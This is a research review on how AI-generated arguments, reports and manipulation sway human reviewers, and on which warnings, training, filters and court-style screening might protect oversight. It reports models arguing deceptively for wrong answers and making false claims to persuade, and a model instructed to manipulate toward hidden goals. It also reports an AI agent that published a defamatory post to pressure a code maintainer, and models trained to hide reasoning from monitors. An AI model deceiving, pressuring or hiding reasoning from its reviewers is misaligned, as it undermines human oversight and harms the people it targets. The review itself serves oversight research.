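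| Who the quiz takers talked to | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2 percent right. Claude's deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by about 15 points from that baseline, nearly twice as much as human deception did. In a second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, deception lowered accuracy from 75.3 to 57.8 percent.

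Claude's honest arguments had a larger effect than its deceptive ones, relative to how far people's accuracy could rise or fall. People answered 70.2 percent of the questions correctly on their own. Honest arguments raised this by 12.2 points, which removed about 41 percent of the errors, while deceptive arguments lowered it by 15.1 points, which removed about 22 percent of the correct answers. Honest arguments had this advantage probably because many people knew something about the questions. A reviewer facing unfamiliar code would have less of this protection.

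The quiz takers also became more resistant to Claude's arguments for wrong answers, whose success rate fell by about 1.6 points with each question. Claude's success in arguing for right answers did not decline significantly. Quiz takers complied 60.5 percent of the time after they had stayed confident of a right answer against Claude's arguments, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way. Reviewers may therefore grow more careful after catching an AI system in an error, but this protection depends on their ability to recognize the error.

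Liu and colleagues examined whether Claude's wording explained its influence. Claude wrote an average of 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and used more words that express total certainty, such as "completely". Quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used such words. Hedges such as "maybe" made no detectable difference, which fits the firearms experiments, where jurors mostly overlooked cautious wording. But the researchers did not vary the wording at random, so something else that accompanies words of certainty may have persuaded people.

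### More persuasive and less accurate

The largest experiments on AI persuasion involve ordinary readers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. They measured how far the conversations moved people's agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. They also used AI systems, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

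The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Some techniques from persuasion research, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Conversations with more checkable claims generally persuaded people more.

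Many of those claims were false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers also built a reward model that picked, from at least 12 replies, the one most likely to change the person's mind. With open-source language models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss of accuracy is small, but this part of the experiment comes closest to training on approval, and the researchers had not designed the reward model to prefer false claims.

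Inaccuracy does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They think inaccuracy was probably a by-product of producing so many claims. Not every form of training involves a trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness. Training the open-source models to imitate successful conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate without significantly changing how persuasive the models were.

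These conversations looked like well-supported arguments, so a reviewer watching for an emotional or evasive tone could miss the manipulation. Under the conditions that persuaded people most, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7 percent of them were inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation. A reviewer who checked only two or three claims could easily find that all of them were true. However, the participants were not checking anything, and changing one's opinion about a policy is different from approving a false report.

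Explanations can have a similar effect even in a single message. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people rated how far they believed true and false news headlines before and after seeing an AI system's verdict. The researchers had the language model GPT-3 complete phrases such as "This is false because..." for true headlines and "This is true because..." for false ones. Some participants saw only the misleading verdict, and others also saw the explanation. Deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in false headlines. This matters for oversight because a company may require an AI system to explain itself as a safeguard, even though readers cannot tell a sound explanation from an invented one.

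### Google DeepMind's manipulation tests

AI companies have begun to test their own models for manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of the four areas of severe risk that the company's safety rules cover, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. In a March statement, Google DeepMind (2026) describes an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior, causing severe harm.

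The company published its methods in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which covers nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a policy, an investment or a health supplement, and then talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. In one version, the researchers told the model to steer people toward a hidden goal with specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that also favored one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

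An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of the model's replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it was given only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy, and both did better than the cards.

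This result casts doubt on Cullen O'Keefe's idea to have a mediator screen out forbidden kinds of argument in a debate. Removing appeals to fear might leave most of an AI system's influence intact, because it can persuade people without them. Some of that influence may be legitimate, since the study counted any change of mind, whether the arguments behind it were good or bad.

The results also varied with the subject. On investments, both versions of the model led more people to stake their bonus on their chosen strategy than the cards did. On health supplements, neither version significantly affected what people did, and the model with only a hidden goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. None of the nine studies asked participants to check the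 model's work, and if persuasion varies this much between kinds of consumer advice, a company can hardly use such a test to predict how its engineers will respond to a misleading safety report.

### Can weak review feed back into training?

In the approval example, only the system changes, but reviewers may change too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026), a position paper that draws on earlier research, argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who must approve one step after another stop looking closely at what they approve. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

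Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a fluent rationale without examining it, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training on such approvals favors confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer even less attentive.

The invented example shows how such a loop could speed up. At first, correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval from 30 to 90 percent, a gain of 60 points. Once reviewers approve 55 percent of wrong answers, the gain is only 35 points. If tired reviewers approved 80 percent of them, the gain would be 10 points, and training would hardly favor accuracy. But the loop would also slow down by then, because wrong answers could gain little more approval.

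Evidence supports parts of this account. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. Wen's reviewers approved more wrong answers after the model's training, although under disputed conditions. The full loop is still hypothetical, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and do not measure it. The quiz experiment suggests an opposing effect, since people who caught the AI arguing for a wrong answer trusted it less afterwards. To test the loop, researchers would have to train a system on its reviewers' approvals over several rounds and measure how many planted errors the same reviewers accepted in each round.

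### An AI agent's attack on a code reviewer

In February 2026, an AI agent put public pressure on a person who had rejected its work. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and reviews code changes that outsiders propose. An account called MJ Rathbun submitted one such change. According to Willison (2026), it responded to a request for a minor performance improvement that the project had labeled as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh closed the submission because the project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code.

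In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh recounts that the agent then researched his past contributions and published a blog post about him. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, put his decision down to insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. It replied to the rejection with a link to the post and later apologized.

The agent may not have acted alone. Its anonymous operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but admitted to giving the agent very little supervision. The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality, which included the instruction "Don't stand down". In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. The AI Incident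 Database lists *Report 6870* (2026) under an incident title in which the agent "allegedly" published the post.

Shambaugh was not persuaded and calls the attack ineffectual, but he thinks a similar one could already work on someone more vulnerable. Whoever was behind it, the attack differs from the manipulation in the experiments because it gave him a personal reason not to reject the code, without giving him any reason to think better of it. A reviewer could judge such a change correctly and still approve it to avoid a public quarrel, and presenting the material better would not prevent that. Open-source projects review code in public, but a company could keep its reviewers' names from the agents whose work they judge.

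## Do warnings, labels and training protect reviewers?

A warning about AI-generated material is the closest equivalent in AI oversight to a judge's instruction to disregard evidence. Both are meant to make people give less weight to information they can still see or remember. Unlike the instruction, a warning can come before the material, and readers usually decide how much less weight to give it.

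Suppose a reviewer opens an AI agent's report on a change to a company's login code. A banner above the report could read "an AI wrote this", "this may be wrong", "this is false" or "this is trying to persuade you to approve the change". Professional reviewers already know the first two facts, so they learn little from those banners, but they can act on a banner that identifies a false claim. However, most experiments on these messages tested members of the public who had no duty to check what they read.

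### "An AI wrote this"

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had. They told the rest nothing about the author.

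The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about 18 percent of the effect. Almost 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain this result. When the researchers left out everyone who doubted the label they saw, the difference was still small, at −0.09 points.

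This was not necessarily a failure of judgment, because an accurate argument is just as good when an AI wrote it, and the label described the model as an expert. Researchers would have to include bad arguments to test whether labels protect people from them.

Other experiments have found that labels have a larger effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people rated the same arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written rather than human-written. Differences in what the experiments measured may explain part of the disagreement, since people can rate an argument as weak and still be swayed by it. In another experiment in the survey, people thought an adviser was less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. Reviewers could therefore tell their company that a label had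 made them more skeptical even if it had not changed what they approved.

### "This may be wrong"

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's disclaimer: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." 603 American participants read either an unrelated article or a one-sided ChatGPT-generated article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how much readers of the one-sided article agreed with its claims. Another group first read a passage on why AI systems produce biased and invented information. This lowered their general trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced other readers.

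In a second experiment, with 620 people, the article cited invented experts and statistics. The researchers lengthened the passage about AI's weaknesses and added a debunking after the article, with a statement that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and a summary of the main criticisms of the theory. The shares below are estimates from the published test statistics, using the same formula as for instructions to disregard and assuming groups of equal size.

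| What readers of the article received | Share of its influence removed |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer (first experiment) | 10% (not significant) |
| Passage on AI's weaknesses (first experiment) | 11% (not significant) |
| Longer passage on AI's weaknesses (second experiment) | 30% (not significant, *p* = 0.071) |
| Debunking (second experiment) | 43% |
| Longer passage and debunking (second experiment) | 76% |

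Spearing and colleagues conclude that only the combination eliminated the article's influence. The remaining 24 percent was not significantly different from zero, but the data only weakly favor zero over a small effect. The debunking also did not do significantly better than the longer passage, so the experiment does not show that a specific correction works better than a general warning.

The researchers suggest that readers of the passage became suspicious but knew too little economics to see which arguments were wrong. A reviewer of unfamiliar code could easily have the same problem. But the participants received a flat fee and had no task that required checking. "Check important info" may be more useful to a reviewer who has the source material and enough time to read it.

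### "This is false"

False information often continues to affect people's reasoning even after a clear correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the standard experiment. People read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and then read that there were no such liquids. When they are later asked what could have caused the explosions, many still mention the liquids, even though they remember the details of the story well.

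The size of the effect is uncertain. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of *r* = −0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, seven to ten times as large. In the studies covered by *Debunking*, misinformation initially shifted people's beliefs by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations. Effects that large suggest that participants knew almost nothing else about the subject. If so, the higher estimate would apply mainly to reviewers who depend on a single account.

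Both meta-analyses identify conditions that make corrections less effective and could easily arise in AI review. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the false information came from a credible source, people saw it several times, or the correction was delayed. An agent's report might repeat a false claim in its summary, body and conclusion, and a monitor might flag the claim a day later. According to *Debunking*, misinformation also persists more when people have thought of reasons to support it. A conscientious reviewer may do this while working out why a change is safe.

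One explanation for the effect is that a correction leaves a gap in people's understanding, which they fill with the false account because they have no other. If so, a warning should include the true account. For example, "the billing system reads this database every night" would be better than "this database is not an unused copy", which doesn't tell the reviewer what the database is. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, also found that rebuttals (*r* = 0.38) corrected beliefs more than warnings beforehand (*r* = 0.16).

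Deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, are a stricter test because the warning concerns the whole item. The EU's AI Act requires people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether such disclosure is enough. In two experiments with 175 and 275 Americans, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. A control group watched a version with background noise hiding the incriminating words. In the third experiment, 223 people in Britain watched a vegan influencer appear to confess to eating meat.

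The second experiment used both a deepfake and a real recording of an actor reading the same script. Participants rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), and the control group averaged −0.29.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfake videos exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

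The specific warning removed about 63 percent of the deepfake's influence. The general warning removed about 58 percent, even though it did not make people any more likely to think that the video was fake. The general warning also made the real confession less convincing, so Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings. The specific warning had a similar effect when the researchers attached it to the real video. A monitor's false alarm might likewise make an honest report less convincing.

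About half of the people who believed the warning still relied on the video. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning said the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 (54 percent) still judged the official guilty because of what he said in it. In the control group, 12 percent judged him guilty on the basis of the video. Among people who believed the warning in the second and third experiments, 45 percent and 50 percent did so.

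These figures probably overstate how irrational people were. The researchers counted "maybe yes" as belief, and someone who thinks a video may be fake can consistently think the man in it may be guilty. The official was also fictional, so some participants may have treated the video as the story they had to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out.

A larger study produced the same pattern. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, using a video in which a fake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced the video's effect on guilt ratings, but warned viewers still gave higher ratings than people who never saw the video. Adding that the witness had fraud convictions did not make the warning more effective. The warning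 also lowered trust in a separate voiceover that introduced the witness. A flag on one claim in AI-generated material could similarly make a reviewer doubt the accurate test results beside it.

The evidence is more mixed on whether discredited information keeps affecting people's impressions of a person. *Did he or didn't he?* pooled three experiments and found no conclusive evidence that it does, although the results don't rule out a moderate effect on what people inferred about the person. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage deepfakes did to politicians' reputations.

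### "This is trying to persuade you"

The closest test of a warning about persuasion used political advertising. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with a total of 1,767 participants, who each rated the persuasiveness of 15 Facebook ads on a five-point scale. Ten of the ads matched the participant's personality, and five of those ten came with a pop-up warning. In the later studies, the warning was that the ad appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

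People rated the matched ads 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive than the others. The pop-up lowered their ratings by 0.03 points in two studies and 0.06 in the third, and only the last result was significant (*p* = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues conclude that the pop-up had practically no effect, but they treat any effect below 0.126 points as practically zero. That threshold is 59 to 85 percent of the matched ads' advantage, so a pop-up could remove most of the advantage and still count as having practically no effect. Their best estimates are that the pop-up removed 12, 22 and 37 percent of the advantage in the three studies.

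The pop-up described the ad's style but not the conclusion the advertiser wanted people to reach. Some participants may have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the ad suited them. Mock jurors responded much more strongly when a judge warned that a lawyer might be manipulating them, but that warning gave them a reason to doubt the evidence itself. Telling a reviewer that an agent is seeking approval would probably add little, since the agent's request already makes that obvious.

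### How long does training last?

Training can go further than a warning by teaching people how manipulation works. The most studied kind is psychological inoculation, in which people learn that someone may try to mislead them and practice on weakened examples. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tracked the effects of three forms of inoculation over time in five experiments with 11,759 members of the public: a text that prepared people for a misleading claim about climate scientists, a game in which players spread fake news, and a short video about emotionally manipulative language. The table gives the benefit over a control group in standard deviations.

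| Training | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

The researchers are less confident about the video than these figures suggest. They write in their discussion that its effect lost significance within two weeks without a reminder. The text's effect lasted longer, but the text prepared people for the specific claim they met later. AI companies can rarely predict which false claims their reviewers will see, so they would mostly have to teach general techniques, as the game and the video did.

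The benefit of refresher training depended on its content. People who watched a second video about how to spot manipulative language still showed a benefit of 0.44 standard deviations after 29 days. Those whose refresher video only reminded them of the threat showed a benefit of 0.26, hardly more than the 0.23 without any refresher. Memory of the training also predicted its lasting effect better than motivation to resist misinformation did. Reviewers would probably gain more from regular practice on new examples than from repeated reminders that AI systems can deceive them.

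### Does training create general distrust?

A trained reviewer who rejects more bad outputs may have become better at recognizing them, or may simply be rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two by comparing how often a person rejects bad and good items:

*d′ = z(share of bad outputs rejected) − z(share of good outputs rejected)*

Here *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve, and a higher *d′* means the person is better at telling good from bad. Suppose training raises a reviewer's rejection rate from 60 to 75 percent for bad outputs and from 5 to 10 percent for good ones. The false acceptance rate falls from 40 to 25 percent, but *d′* rises only from 1.90 to 1.96, so the fall comes mostly from a greater willingness to reject. If 20 of every 1,000 outputs are bad, the trained reviewer catches three more of them but also rejects 49 more good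 ones.

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation makes people better at judging news or only more skeptical of it. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more skeptical overall. An earlier reanalysis of five experiments on two inoculation games found that players called more of everything false and were no better at telling true from fake. The newer analysis is much larger, but two of its five researchers also worked on the inoculation experiments by Maertens and colleagues, so an independent test would be valuable.

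Other kinds of instruction have had clearer drawbacks. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. People held fewer false beliefs afterwards but became more skeptical. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that training on health news made people more suspicious of accurate stories about cancer.

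Some of this skepticism may come from the design of the experiments. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that the number of false items in a study can affect how skeptical people become. Training reviewers mostly on planted deceptions could likewise make them too skeptical for their actual work, where nearly everything they see may be sound.

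### Using AI to discover manipulation techniques

Existing training covers tricks that human propagandists use, and AI systems may find others. Some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed using AI to search for them. A developer would train one model to convince people of both true and false statements. A second model would study the first model's successes, pick out techniques that work at least as well for falsehoods as for truths, and describe them clearly enough for a person to recognize. The developer would then teach these techniques to reviewers, test whether the reviewers had become harder to fool, and repeat this with each new generation of models. The same list could help another AI warn reviewers as they work.

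The main objection is that criminals, autocrats and political operatives could use the results too. Critics compare the idea to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. The techniques would be hard to keep secret, because reviewers can hardly learn to resist a technique without learning what it is, and written descriptions could end up in the training data of other models.

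Training that describes a manipulation technique could also help people use it, and how serious this risk is depends on the technique. A way to get faulty code past a hurried reviewer is of little use to a propagandist, so a company could teach it fairly widely. A new way to frighten voters would be far more dangerous to publish and less relevant to most reviewers.

It is also unclear how much a list of manipulative techniques would help reviewers. Google DeepMind's model was about as good at changing people's views on policy when it used recognizable manipulative techniques much less often. If much of a model's influence comes from fluent and plausible claims, reviewers who know every technique on the list would still have to check the claims.

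### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little attention to signs that it is wrong. This duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

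On this evidence, awareness is probably not enough. Making people aware of automation bias is like giving them the passage about AI's weaknesses, which lowered their trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of the article they were reading. Someone who knows about the bias still has to notice when it is happening and work out how much to correct for it. However, none of these experiments tested professional overseers, who may be better able to act on what they know.

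Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. These powers help overseers act on their awareness of automation bias. A recruiter who knows about the bias can do little with a bare score of 34 out of 100, but with the application, ten minutes to read it and the authority to overrule the score, they can check the score and change it if it is wrong.

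## What can be withheld from reviewers?

Reviewers who have been warned or trained still see the misleading material. Courts prefer to keep such material from the jury altogether, and they tell jurors to disregard it when that fails. Under Rule 103 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, judges must run jury trials, as far as practicable, so that nobody suggests inadmissible evidence to the jury "by any means".

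### How courts separate screening from deciding

A lawyer who expects the other side to mention an old conviction can ask the judge before trial to forbid it. If the judge agrees, the jurors never learn that there was anything to forbid. If the question comes up during the trial, the judge can send the jury out, hear the lawyers and the witness, and call the jury back after ruling. Judges may consider almost anything when making these rulings, because the only evidence rules that bind them are those on privilege. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed stating explicitly that whoever offers evidence must show that the facts its admissibility depends on are more likely than not true.

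New York once let the same jury decide whether a confession was voluntary and whether the defendant was guilty. Jurors who found that the police had forced the confession were supposed to ignore it. In *Jackson v. Denno* (1964), the Supreme Court struck this procedure down, partly because jurors who thought a forced confession was true might be unable to ignore it.

Prosecutors divide the work in a similar way when investigators seize a lawyer's files, which may contain privileged advice that the prosecution has no right to read. A filter team of agents and lawyers who do not work on the case reads the files first and passes on only what is not privileged. Defendants object that the filter team belongs to the same department as the prosecutors. In 2019 a federal appeals court agreed with a law firm that raised this objection, and held that a judge should decide what is privileged.

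AI companies could follow the rule behind these arrangements by having one person screen the material and another make the decision. In trials without a jury, judges do both, which is how those in the contract dispute came to be swayed by a conversation they had themselves excluded. In AI oversight, one employee could read an agent's full report and pass a checked summary to a second, who approves or rejects the action. One proposal for handling very persuasive systems would let only a few designated staff talk to a newly trained model, and would give them no power to change code or access permissions. A screener whom the model had won over could then do little direct harm, but could still slant the summary. The arrangement therefore relies on persuasion weakening as it passes from one person to another.

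### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rulemakers have spent three years considering whether AI output needs its own test for admission as evidence. Under Rule 702, a human expert may testify only if the judge finds that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably. An expert who relies on an AI tool must show that the tool is reliable too. But the rule does not clearly apply when no expert testifies, for example when the person presenting a facial recognition match merely "pressed the button". Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives a starker example from law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

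Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The version published in August 2025, reproduced in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert and exempted simple scientific instruments. According to its meeting agenda, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases.

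Rule 707 is not in force and may never take effect. In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend it and redrafted it for further study. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, and the other side would have to receive reasonable notice. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission from the advocacy group LCJ. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

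Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The committee had doubted that it would apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin answers that the hearsay framework already has a well-developed way to sort statements courts should admit from those they should not.

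The redraft would put the burden on whoever wants to use the AI's output, before the jury sees it. A company could similarly withhold an agent's safety reports from an approver until someone who understands the agent has shown how often its reports are accurate. This would keep out unreliable systems, but not a misleading passage from a system that is usually right.

A companion draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), applies only when someone challenges an item of evidence. The challenger must first offer evidence that AI fabricated the item, and the other side must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee's reporter has suggested eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge, such as missing metadata or a gap in the chain of custody. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that at most two of the eight concern what a person can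 see or hear in the item itself. Reviewers of AI reports may likewise learn more from the record of how a report was produced than from reading it closely.

### When does removing a cue improve judgment?

These gates admit or exclude a whole item, whereas blinding can remove part of it. For example, journals that hide an author's name from peer reviewers still send them the paper. Ballantyne and Celniker (2024), in *No Peeking*, report that scientists have no consensus on when, how much or why to blind peer review, but they defend blinding as the default.

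Robert MacCoun, a psychologist and law professor, analyzed blinding in the Brunswik Society's newsletter (Brunswik Society, 2021) using the lens model, which describes how people judge something they cannot observe directly. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who uses cues such as today's temperature to predict tomorrow's weather. Each cue has a validity (how well it tracks the truth) and a weight (how much the judge relies on it). People judge well when the weights match the validities, and blinding reduces the weight of one cue to zero.

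A simple version of the model shows when this helps. Let *x* measure how confident a report sounds compared with the average report, *b* the amount of real quality that each unit of confidence indicates, and *w* the amount that the reviewer credits to it. The cue then contributes an error of

*(w − b)x* if the reviewer sees it, and *−bx* if the reviewer does not.

If *b* is positive, removing the cue reduces the error only when *w* is more than twice *b*, or when *w* is negative. Suppose a confident tone indicates 2 extra points of quality on a 100-point scale. A reviewer who adds 7 points for it is off by 5, and would be off by only 2 without it. A reviewer who adds 3 points is off by 1, so hiding the tone would make this reviewer's judgment worse. And if the tone indicates nothing about quality, any weight on it does harm. (All this assumes that the reviewer's other mistakes are unrelated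 to the tone and stay the same when it disappears.)

A reviewer can't easily measure *b* and *w*, but a company can. It could estimate *b* by comparing tone with correctness across outputs whose quality it knows, and *w* by giving reviewers the same content in different tones to see how far their ratings move. It would have to repeat the measurement, because training on approval tends to push *b* toward zero. Hiding the tone from raters has a second benefit, because training can't reward a feature that raters never see.

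### Filters for AI-generated text

The mildest filter proposed for AI review deletes a system's praise of its own work and its claims of confidence, but keeps its argument. A stronger one has a weaker AI model rephrase the text, so that wording chosen for its effect on the reader is less likely to survive. An even stronger one fixes the format, so that the system can only fill in a form or produce certain kinds of output, such as code, mathematical proofs or scientific text. Some proposals also limit contact, for example to one message every four minutes, with an hour's break after each hour.

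Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt (2023) tested rephrasing for a different purpose in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They trained language models to conceal steps of their reasoning in ordinary-looking text. With the right kind of paraphrasing, the best codes they found could carry no more than 3 bits of information per kilobyte of text. But a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, which is usually what makes a claim persuasive. This fits the DNA experiment, in which a vaguer, more hesitant version of the testimony did not significantly change mock jurors' verdicts.

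No published experiment appears to have compared reviewers' false acceptance rates on filtered and unfiltered AI reports. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (2023) proposes research on algorithms that hide information likely to harm human judgment. The general idea therefore has supporters outside AI safety, but it is still mostly a proposal.

Training makes the choice of filter harder. If developers train a system on ratings of its rephrased reports, they reward whatever still persuades people after rephrasing. Some proposals for rephrasing therefore forbid training on those ratings. This keeps training from weakening the filter, but it also means developers can't train on the ratings least affected by tone.

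### A code change before and after filtering

Suppose an agent has changed a company's login code and submits this invented report:

> I carefully examined the login system and found a redundant check. The gateway already verifies every session token, so I removed the second check, in line with best practice. All 212 tests pass. I could not run the mobile app's tests and am less sure about that route, but I am highly confident that the change is safe.

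A filter deletes self-praise and statements of confidence, and sorts the rest into a form:

> Change: removes the second check of the session token. Reason: duplicate. Tests passed: 212 of 212. Not tested: mobile app.

| Original wording | After filtering | What the reviewer lost |
|---|---|---|
| "I carefully examined the login system" | Deleted | Nothing checkable |
| "The gateway already verifies every session token" | "Duplicate" | The place to look for the other check |
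| "In line with best practice" | Deleted | An appeal to authority that names no authority |
| "All 212 tests pass" | Kept | Nothing |
| "Less sure about that route" | Deleted | The agent's doubt about the mobile app |
| "Highly confident that the change is safe" | Deleted | A useful signal only if the agent's confidence tracks its accuracy |

Suppose the mobile app does not go through the gateway, so the check the agent removed was the only one protecting it. The original report included a claim about the gateway and a doubt about the mobile app, which a careful reviewer might have connected. The filtered report shows only what looks like a routine gap in the testing. But a hurried reviewer might have stopped reading the original at "highly confident" and approved it.

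A better filter would delete only the claims that favor approval, and keep expressions of doubt and any detail that helps the reviewer decide where to check. Courts draw a similar distinction when they admit some hearsay because the statement went against the speaker's interests. However, reviewers may overlook the doubts, as mock jurors overlooked the firearms examiner's caveats.

### Showing each person only a small piece

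Another protection is to split the material so that nobody reads a long persuasive passage. The idea goes back to 2016, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the problem of security amplification. Some inputs will make an overseer, human or AI, behave badly. Security amplification aims to combine many such overseers into a system for which bad inputs are harder to find. He suggested breaking each task into small steps, so that each overseer answers a short question and none sees the whole input.

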